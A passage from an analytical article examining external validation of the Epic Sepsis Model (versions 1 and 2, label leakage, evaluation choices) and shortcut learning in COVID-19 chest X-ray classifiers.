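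Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the configuration hypothetical and objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital does before it turns the model on. It considered 6 a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic rejected the description of the model as secret because administrators at customer hospitals can see the full formula, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

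The objection about the threshold is weak. The hospital's operations committee had chosen 6 for its own alerts, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could only increase the share of missed cases, and it would leave the AUC unchanged. It would also delay the alerts. EHRIntelligence describes another evaluation in which clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached thresholds of 8 to 10. The objection about the 183 patients is fairer. They are the flagged patients who did not get antibiotics in time, and an alert might have helped them. There would have been about 38 stays with an alert for each such patient.

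Epic had better support from studies of what happened after hospitals turned the alerts on. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* covers a second study, in which septic patients got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. Burgin and colleagues found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Even the favourable results are compatible with an AUC of 0.63, because an alert can speed up treatment for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis.

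Singh replied that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and when it begins.

### Billing codes, antibiotics and late scores

According to Singh, Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Billing practice varies between hospitals and departments, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may never receive the billing code. A model trained this way learns to predict which patients doctors will recognise as septic. The Michigan researchers instead tested how well it predicted sepsis as defined by clinical criteria.

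Bennett and colleagues, who included an Epic employee, had tested the model using a definition of sepsis closer to Epic's own. They used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis in 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. By that definition, 18% of stays involved sepsis, more than twice Michigan's rate, and the model's AUC was 0.73. The older warning score that the hospitals were using had an AUC of 0.62. Colorado's patients may also have been easier to rank by risk than Michigan's, so the change of definition may not explain all of the difference between Colorado's AUC of 0.73 and Michigan's 0.63.

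The timing of the scores has a larger effect, which a second Michigan team measured directly. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covered 77,582 hospital stays between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The team took each stay's highest score, first from the whole stay and then from shorter and shorter periods.

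| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis are the same in all three rows. A hospital would get a PPV of 5% by picking patients at random, because 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis.

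Antibiotic orders are a likely reason for the drop. The model uses them as a predictor, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects an infection. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the health data probably encode clinicians' suspicion. The results for blood cultures, which doctors order when they strongly suspect sepsis, also fit this explanation. Excluding every score after a blood culture order, with no other restriction on treatment, cut the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while excluding scores after an order for fluids cut it only to 0.61.

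As with the hip fracture network's shortcuts, testing the model at a new hospital may not reveal this leakage, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. Researchers have to discard the late scores to expose it.

Leakage explains only part of the drop. Models also have less information early in a stay, and Kamran and colleagues estimated how much this matters by training a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before the first order. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15 over the same interval, and the additional 0.06 is a rough estimate of what it gained from doctors' orders in that period.

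Taking each patient's highest score also distorts the comparison. Patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours and the others for 86, so counting the whole stay gave the septic patients about three times as many chances of a high score and inflated the 0.87. In the second row, the patients without sepsis had more chances, because they kept accumulating scores until they left, while half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission. The 0.62 may therefore be somewhat too low as a measure of how well the model ranks patients at any given moment.

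Other hospitals also found that the alerts came late. In Colorado, the score reached 5 a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, which clinicians usually order when they suspect sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits in 2023 to two emergency departments in Houston, where the first version was still new. Among patients with both sepsis and an alert, half the alerts came after the onset, and the median lead time was zero. The 7,183 alerts had a PPV of 7.6% if sepsis had to follow within six hours, and 31.4% if it could occur at any time in the stay. Clinicians saw the alerts, and the definition of sepsis required orders for antibiotics and a blood culture, so some alerts may have prompted the orders that made them count as correct.

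Michigan's AUC of 0.63 was 0.13 below the bottom of Epic's range and 0.20 below the top. Changing only which scores counted moved the AUC at Michigan by 0.25, so a different target and different timing could explain the entire gap even if the patients were no different. The Colorado result suggests that they explain only part of it. If that result is typical of new hospitals when diagnosis codes define sepsis and late scores count, then the target and timing account for about 0.10 of the gap, and the change of hospital accounts for 0.03 to 0.10.

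That estimate is crude, because Colorado may have been one of the three systems that supplied Epic's data, which Epic has not publicly named, and because Colorado and Michigan differ in their patients as well as in how researchers defined sepsis. A proper answer would require evaluating the model on Michigan's patients by Epic's own rules. Still, the evidence suggests that differences in target and timing explain most of the gap, so it would be a mistake to cite the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 as the effect of moving a model to new patients.

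### Nine hospitals, one model

Differences between hospitals are easier to see when the same researchers test the model at several of them. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested it on more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the results for each hospital from Lyons and colleagues.

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUC |
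|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell from other problems in people who are already very ill, and that the model may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

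A change in prevalence alone does not change the AUC, so the sepsis rate is more likely a marker for a sicker population, in which patients without sepsis also have abnormal vital signs and laboratory results. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUC is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without hospitals A and B. Hospital H had an AUC of only 0.60 with a sepsis rate of 6.5%, so something else must matter. With nine hospitals and several traits that tend to occur together, the data cannot show which trait is responsible.

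The spread of 0.18 is about as large as the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Real differences between hospitals can therefore make the model perform much worse, even if they were not the main reason for the Michigan result.

Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with the two from Michigan and got a pooled AUC of 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's. Their measure of heterogeneity, I², was 99.7%, which is the share of the variation between results beyond what chance in sampling would produce. I² is a poor guide to the size of the differences here, because studies this large have almost no sampling error and even small differences would push it close to 100%. The range from 0.54 to 0.72 is more useful to a hospital considering the model.

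The pooled figure's 922,754 encounters also probably include many stays counted twice, because two of its three studies cover the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods. Patel and colleagues used the AUC of 0.62 from Kamran and colleagues. Choosing the 0.87 or the 0.47 instead would have made the model look much better or much worse on the same patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the range of published external AUCs as 0.47 to 0.83, and at least the lower end depends on which scores the researchers counted.

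### Alerts in the spring of 2020

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan turned off the model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many. The pandemic did not affect the AUC of 0.63, because that validation covered hospital stays only through October 2019.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression by counting alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on an average day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

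The percentage of patients who triggered alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer patients who were sicker on average. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the percentage from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day.

It is less certain that these were false alarms. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the deactivation to false alerts and explains them by a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This would be concept shift, because a feverish patient with abnormal vital signs often had a bacterial infection before 2020, but in April 2020 the same readings often meant COVID-19. However, Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and severe COVID-19 can damage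 organs in the way that defines sepsis. An alert for such a patient might be correct but still of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. This suggests that the main change was in how many patients crossed a fixed threshold, which Michigan could not have detected from the AUC.

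## The second Epic Sepsis Model, trained anew at each health system

Epic began developing a new sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). It released the model in the second half of 2022. The company changed the type of model, the outcome it predicts and the patients whose data are used to train it.

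The second version uses gradient-boosted trees instead of the first version's regression. Training builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and the score combines them all. Trees can capture combinations of variables, such as a heart rate that is worrying only when blood pressure is low.

The second model predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades organ failure. An infection counts as suspected if doctors order a culture of blood or another body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics at around the same time. This definition matches the illness more closely than billing codes do, but it still misses patients whose infections nobody treats.

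Epic also began recommending that customers train the model on their own patients before using it in care, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic told TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that it had designed this feature to address differences between sites. Local training ought to help if a model fails at new hospitals because their patients and records differ from those in its training data. It also means that each health system runs a different model under the same name. Testing such a model on later patients from the same system is temporal validation, even if the study includes several systems.

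By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Four health systems after the switch

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, starting when each system switched to it. The encounters included emergency visits that did not lead to admission. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. The researchers discarded scores from after sepsis began and found the threshold at each system that would catch 60% of cases.

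| Health system | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

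Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, and this time these figures were a reasonable estimate of performance at other sites.

The researchers also ran the first version silently on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity from 7% to 14%. The new version did better at every site and threshold, and the gap in AUC between the best and worst sites shrank from 0.19 to 0.10. This is a much better comparison than one with the 2021 AUC of 0.63, which came from different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

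The comparison may slightly favour the new version. Staff were seeing its alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that define a sepsis case, as in Houston. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and staff had already been getting alerts from the old version.

The second version seems to depend much less on doctors' orders than the first. When the researchers excluded every score that followed the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. A similar restriction had lowered the first version's AUC at Michigan from 0.62 to 0.47.

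The sensitivity of 60% was calculated without some sepsis cases. Epic advises customers to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, that removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the threshold of 14 catches about 42% of Michigan's cases. An early warning could have done little for most of the excluded patients, but a hospital that reads "60%" as a share of all its sepsis cases will overestimate how many the model catches.

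### What a shared threshold would do

The thresholds in the table run from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan used 37, it would miss every septic patient whose score peaked between 14 and 36, whom it now catches. If Emory used 14, it would catch more than 60% of its cases, but staff would also get alerts for everyone whose score peaked in that range, most of whom would not have sepsis.

Epic suggests starting evaluation at a threshold of 25. At that threshold, the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. It would catch more than 60% at the other three health systems, but with more false alarms than the table shows. Hospitals therefore cannot copy each other's thresholds or compare scores, even when they use the same product.

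Michigan needs a much lower threshold than MetroHealth. A likely reason is that Michigan's model is worse at separating patients with sepsis from those without it, so fewer of its septic patients reach high scores. Differences in how common sepsis is do not explain the thresholds, because Michigan's sepsis rate is more than twice MetroHealth's, and more sepsis should push scores up.

Even when each health system chooses its own alert threshold, the workload differs. Per 1,000 encounters, staff at Michigan would get alerts on about 188 patients, 25 of whom would have sepsis, while staff at MetroHealth would get alerts on about 50, 11 of whom would have sepsis.

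Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at finding sepsis already present when patients arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. Between 60% and 72% of cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, compared with 39% to 44% at Michigan and Oregon. Michigan and Oregon also contributed only large referral centres, which treat more complicated patients. Local training fits the model to such patients but cannot make it easy to distinguish those with sepsis from those without.

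### Three definitions of sepsis at Mass General Brigham

Dutta and colleagues, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), tested one model on the same patients under different definitions of sepsis. Mass General Brigham, a system of nine acute care hospitals in the northeastern United States, had trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023. Epic set the model's design and list of inputs, and local staff matched those inputs to their own records. The researchers then ran the model silently on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024.

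The researchers used three definitions of sepsis. The model was trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. SEP-1, which US hospitals use to report the quality of their sepsis care, is based on signs of inflammation together with organ failure. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires organ failure and sustained antibiotic treatment. The PPVs below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

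| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Median hours from arrival to onset | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The AUC varied by 0.09 between definitions, almost as much as it varied between the four health systems. A hospital whose model scored 0.85 by one definition could easily conclude that it was worse than a neighbour's model that scored 0.94 by another, even if the two models were identical.

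The model did not have its highest AUC on the definition it was trained to predict. This may be partly because the researchers counted scores only up to the onset of sepsis, and the Adult Sepsis Event usually dates the onset earliest, which leaves the model with the least information. SEP-1 also selects patients with abnormal vital signs and blood results, which are among the model's inputs.

The definitions rank differently by PPV because SEP-1 cases were rarer. If SEP-1 cases had been as common as Sepsis-3 cases, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the PPV under SEP-1 would have been about 15%.

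The choice of which patients to include affects the AUC at least as much. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of these patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the Sepsis-3 cases, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. A ward team choosing which of its patients to check first should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

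Dutta and colleagues also found that performance did not fall when they discarded scores that followed orders for cultures or antibiotics. This is weak evidence for Sepsis-3, because their definition already dated the onset to the culture or the antibiotics, so few scores were left to discard. Discarding scores after the first lactate order, which is not part of the definition, cut the AUC to 0.75. That drop may exaggerate the model's dependence on orders. A measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients. The results from the four health systems are more informative about whether the model depends on orders.

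The researchers calculated the AUC for each week of the test and detected no drift over five and a half months. The test began in March 2024, more than nine months after the training data ended, so the researchers could not detect any earlier decline from the weekly figures. But the AUC was 0.89 at that point, so performance had not collapsed.

### Each patient's highest score, or every score

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and researchers have to decide how to turn hundreds of scores into one AUC. Suppose it scores two patients once an hour for four hours. The first is about to develop sepsis and scores 10, 30, 10 and 10. The second never develops it and scores 20, 15, 5 and 5. If only each patient's highest score counts, the model ranks them correctly (30 against 20) and the AUC is 1. If every score counts, the model ranks 10 of the 16 pairs of scores correctly and the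 AUC is 0.63.

Tuttle and colleagues measured this difference on real patients in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). They used 31,951 hospital encounters from August to October 2024 at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system around Boston, where the model was running silently. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of these encounters (3.3%).

The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86. The prediction-level analysis looked at each patient every hour, starting two hours after admission, and compared the highest score from the past two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. The weighted average of the AUCs for each hour of the stay was 0.62. At a threshold of 25, the PPV was 14.5% in the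 patient-level analysis and 4% in the prediction-level analysis, or about six false alerts for each correct one compared with 24.

Several things lower the prediction-level figure. A high score a day before onset counts as a false alarm in the prediction-level analysis, while the patient-level analysis ignores it. Low scores in the last hours before onset also count against the model, even if another score in that period was high. Half the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours. Each of them counts once in the patient-level analysis and is usually easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis, but they contribute few scores to the prediction-level analysis, which gives more weight to the sicker patients who stay.

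Scoring every prediction does not always lower the AUC this much. At Mass General Brigham, the prediction-level AUC was 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and at the four health systems it was 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. The Tufts model had no local training, which may explain some of the difference, but the evaluation method may also explain some of it. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of admission, and scores were highest in the first two hours. An analysis that pools all hours can produce a higher AUC because the model's scores are high early in the stay, when sepsis is most likely. Comparing patients only within the same hour of their stay removes this effect.

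Using each patient's highest score does not always raise a model's AUC. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Lichtner (2026) applied a neural network trained on American intensive care patients to 40,132 stays in Berlin. With hourly scores, the AUC was 0.84 on held-out American patients and 0.67 in Berlin. Using each Berlin patient's highest score gave a similar AUC to the hourly scores there, but it rose by 0.08 when Lichtner shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match the time that septic patients had spent in intensive care before onset. As with the first version at Michigan, the direction of the bias depends on which group has the longer records.

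The two analyses suit different uses. If an alert puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the hospital needs to know whether the model flags the right patients. If each alert interrupts a nurse who must decide right away what to do, the prediction-level PPV is closer to what the nurse will experience. At the four health systems, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

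Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce this burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms muted later, useful alerts. Part of the drop comes from the calculation itself, though, because muting removes the patients the model has just scored highest.

### How much local training contributed

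The second version fixed much of what was wrong with the first, but nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from local training. Wong and colleagues could not test the model without tuning because all four health systems had tuned it. The best available evidence is from Tufts, where the untuned version reached a patient-level AUC of 0.86, matching the top of the range Epic reported. The new outcome and the new type of model may therefore account for much of the improvement. To measure the effect of local training, researchers would have to run tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, as they did with the old and new models.

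Training the model locally did not put its scores on a common scale or remove the differences between sites, and most alerts are still false. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV stayed below 50% even at thresholds that few patients reached.

It is also too early to know how these models' performance will change over the years. The longest test period, at Oregon, lasted about 17 months, and Emory's lasted two months. By comparison, the first version's training data were already at least three years old when the Michigan validation began.

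None of the three studies measured whether the new model helps patients. The model could not have helped patients at Tufts and Mass General Brigham, because clinicians did not see its scores. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study of the first version, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. That study used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, so if the alerts led doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

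## COVID-19 detection on chest X-rays

In early 2020, researchers who wanted to train a network to detect COVID-19 had little access to hospital data, so most used images that were free to download. X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from new collections that anyone could add to, and some were copies of figures in journal articles. X-rays of everyone else mostly came from collections made before the pandemic. One popular set, the COVID-19 Radiography Database, had 219 images of COVID-19, 1,341 of normal lungs and 1,345 of viral pneumonia, according to *On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection*.

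In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) traced the contents of COVIDx, a larger set that combined five such collections. Of the 4,347 pneumonia images in their copy, 4,305 came from a single pre-pandemic source. The sources also differed in ways unrelated to disease. One supplied images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and another supplied images of 299 by 299. Disc-shaped markers appeared consistently on the COVID-19 images from a third source, and nearly all the children's X-rays were in the groups without COVID-19.

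Zech and colleagues studied pooled images from two hospitals that both had patients with and without pneumonia, and ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. If all the COVID-19 images come from one group of sources and all the others from another, ranking by source gives an AUC of 1.0. A network can then get a perfect score by recognising the source, and testing it on a random split of the same images can't reveal this. Zech and colleagues could check the AUC within each hospital, but this is impossible for a source with only COVID-19 patients, because calculating an AUC requires patients with and without the disease.

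### An audit of the networks

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested what networks learn from data like this. Janizek calls the problem "worst-case confounding" and says the usual corrections fail when source and diagnosis match perfectly, according to their university's Allen School (2021). Developers had mostly published instructions for building their networks instead of the trained networks, so the team designed a typical network and audited hundreds of variations of it.

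Researchers at the University of Washington's Allen School built one dataset the way published papers had, and used a second, drawn from a single region, to represent new hospitals. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it, but the school reported that their accuracy fell by half on the second. This description is imprecise and should not be read as a halved AUC, which would mean that a near-perfect network did no better than chance.

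Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) later measured the same kind of failure in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They trained one model on COVIDx and another on X-rays of patients at Henry Ford Health in Detroit. All the Detroit patients had been tested for the virus, and those with and without it came from the same hospitals and months.

| Training data | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | Spain (11 hospitals) | US multi-institution set |
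|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing between the two models by internal AUC would have picked the wrong one.

DeGrave and colleagues tested which features their networks relied on. Saliency maps, a kind of heatmap, often highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the image or the patient's diaphragm, though some highlighted the lungs. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The original networks typically changed their predictions when given the altered images, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Together, the maps and alterations suggested that the networks relied on text markers and patient positioning. The team then swapped the text between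 pairs of positive and negative X-rays and found that the networks' performance depended on it.

The swap is the most convincing of these tests because it changes little besides the text. A generative network can change many things at once, including real signs of disease, so someone still has to judge which changes are medically relevant. Saliency maps are even weaker evidence. A highlighted marker suggests a shortcut, but a network that focuses on the lungs may still be using one, because contrast and sharpness vary between X-ray machines and affect the lungs too. None of these methods can show that the researchers have found every shortcut, and measuring how much performance the network will lose at another hospital requires images from that hospital.

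Zhang and colleagues tested directly for contrast and sharpness shortcuts. They took 46,894 normal X-rays from Boston, altered the contrast or sharpness of half, and trained "detective" networks to tell the halves apart. Although trained without any COVID-19 images, these networks separated patients with COVID-19 from the rest on COVIDx, with AUCs of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On the Wisconsin, Spanish and multi-institution images, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, so the disease does not explain the COVIDx result. Unlike a saliency map, this check can be used before anyone has trained a diagnostic model, but it finds only the shortcuts that researchers thought to look for.

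### Better data from one region, and from one health system

DeGrave and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks on the single-region dataset. They expected this dataset to contain fewer shortcuts because its images came from more similar sources, but these networks lost about as much performance on outside images as the others had.

A larger or more uniform dataset can still contain shortcuts. Two hospitals in the same region can use different machines and markers, and a network needs only one consistent difference between the positive and negative images to learn a shortcut. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, but they say that this and their other suggestions are not enough to rule out shortcuts. They also found that changing the data made a large difference, while changing the network's design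 made little.

The Henry Ford data were consistent with that advice, and a model trained on them performed similarly on later patients and at other sites. In an earlier study, *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray*, Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022) had trained the model on 8,066 Henry Ford patients from March to September 2020. Its AUC was 0.82 on patients from the following month, 0.82 in Wisconsin, 0.81 in Spain and 0.79 on the multi-institution set. With the threshold unadjusted, sensitivity was between 45% and 52% on all four test sets, and specificity was between 91% and 95%.

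Models trained on just 100 Henry Ford patients did reasonably well in Spain, with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the COVIDx model, which was trained on 16,648 patients. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 2022 study used another network to remove X-rays with no visible abnormality from both the training and test sets. The filter probably explains little of the gap, since the later Henry Ford model still reached 0.79 in Spain, and its larger test sets suggest that the researchers did not filter them this way. The filter matters more to anyone thinking of using the 2022 study's model, because a hospital cannot exclude infected patients whose lungs look normal. Even with those patients excluded, the model missed about half the cases.

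### 61 papers, none fit for clinical use

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed early papers on COVID-19 imaging with X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020 and kept 319 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. They then excluded 258 for poor documentation or low quality scores and examined the remaining 61 in detail. They judged none of the models in these papers to be of potential clinical use.

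The verdict covers only 61 of the 2,212 papers. A badly documented model may still work, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their screening removed several high-quality papers from leading journals. The 61 were better documented, but 54 of them still had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The most common problem was the choice of patients, which carried a high risk of bias in 45 papers. Small samples were another problem, and 47 papers reported only internal validation.

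Sixteen papers took their pneumonia patients from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, usually without mentioning the children's ages. The COVID-19 patients in such studies were over 40 on average, and the difference in rib cage size is obvious, as *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) points out. A network could do well just by telling children from adults. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from the images and could still identify an image's source with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.9997, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

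External validation should expose such shortcuts, but only if the test images are new. Many public collections contain images taken from one another. Roberts and colleagues call a collection assembled from others and released under a new name a "Frankenstein dataset". The creators of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one of them already contained another. A team that trains on one collection and tests on another may therefore be testing on its own training images. In one of the 13 papers that reported an external test, the "external" dataset included both of the datasets used for training.

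Copies of training images in an external test set can raise a network's measured accuracy a lot. If the network classifies 70% of new images correctly and has memorised the training images that make up half of the test set, its measured accuracy will be 85%. The copies are hard to remove because a resized or re-encoded image may have a new file name and slightly different pixels.

### Tests on hospital patients

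Harkness and colleagues retrained three published network designs on COVIDx and tested them on 1,369 X-rays from Leeds and on a public test set. The networks classified each X-ray as COVID-19, other pneumonia or no pneumonia.

| Design | Accuracy on COVIDx | Accuracy on other public images | Accuracy in Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |

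In Leeds, 611 of the X-rays were of patients with COVID-19. Diagnosing every patient with COVID-19 would have been correct 45% of the time, and none of the networks was more accurate than that.

The Leeds test differed from COVIDx in both the definition of the outcome and the mix of patients, so shortcuts are not the only explanation for its results. Of the 4,305 COVIDx pneumonia images from the main source, only 264 had originally been labelled as pneumonia. The rest showed fluid around the lungs, masses and other conditions. The "normal" images in COVIDx excluded people with other lung abnormalities, which a hospital also has to tell apart from COVID-19.

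The same designs had much lower internal AUCs when trained on hospital data. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten designs, including COVID-Net and CoroNet, on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospital centres. AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 internally and from 0.65 to 0.78 in Leeds, which supplied no training data. The three designs tested on COVIDx in 2021 had all exceeded 0.93.

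An AUC of about 0.7 may be close to the best that chest X-rays allow when patients with few visible signs are included. *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence* found AUCs of 0.67 for radiologists and 0.68 for an AI tool for the same diagnosis. The near-perfect scores of 2020 should have looked suspicious for this reason alone.

The stable results in Leeds may still slightly overstate the networks' accuracy. Harkness and colleagues counted every X-ray from before 2019 as negative, so a network could have scored better, in Leeds as well, by recognising older images. AUCs were lower in Granada, ranging from 0.59 to 0.71. The design with the highest AUC detected 65% of COVID-19 cases in Leeds but only 30% in Granada at the same threshold. The move to another country does not explain all of this fall, because the Granada set used a different definition of a positive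 case, and 76 of its 426 positive X-rays showed no sign of the disease.

A model trained on hospital data can perform worse on new patients even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a University of Chicago model whose AUC fell from 0.76 on its original test set to 0.67 on other patients from the same institution. Age, sex, vaccination, severity and equipment did not explain the drop. The researchers then retrained the model on 200 random resamples of its training data. The average AUC was 0.71 on the original test set and 0.66 on the newer patients, so a gap of 0.05 remained, and no resample reached 0.76. They suspect that the original division of the data was lucky. That may be part of the explanation, but they sampled with replacement, which leaves fewer distinct patients to learn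 from and could lower the scores by itself.

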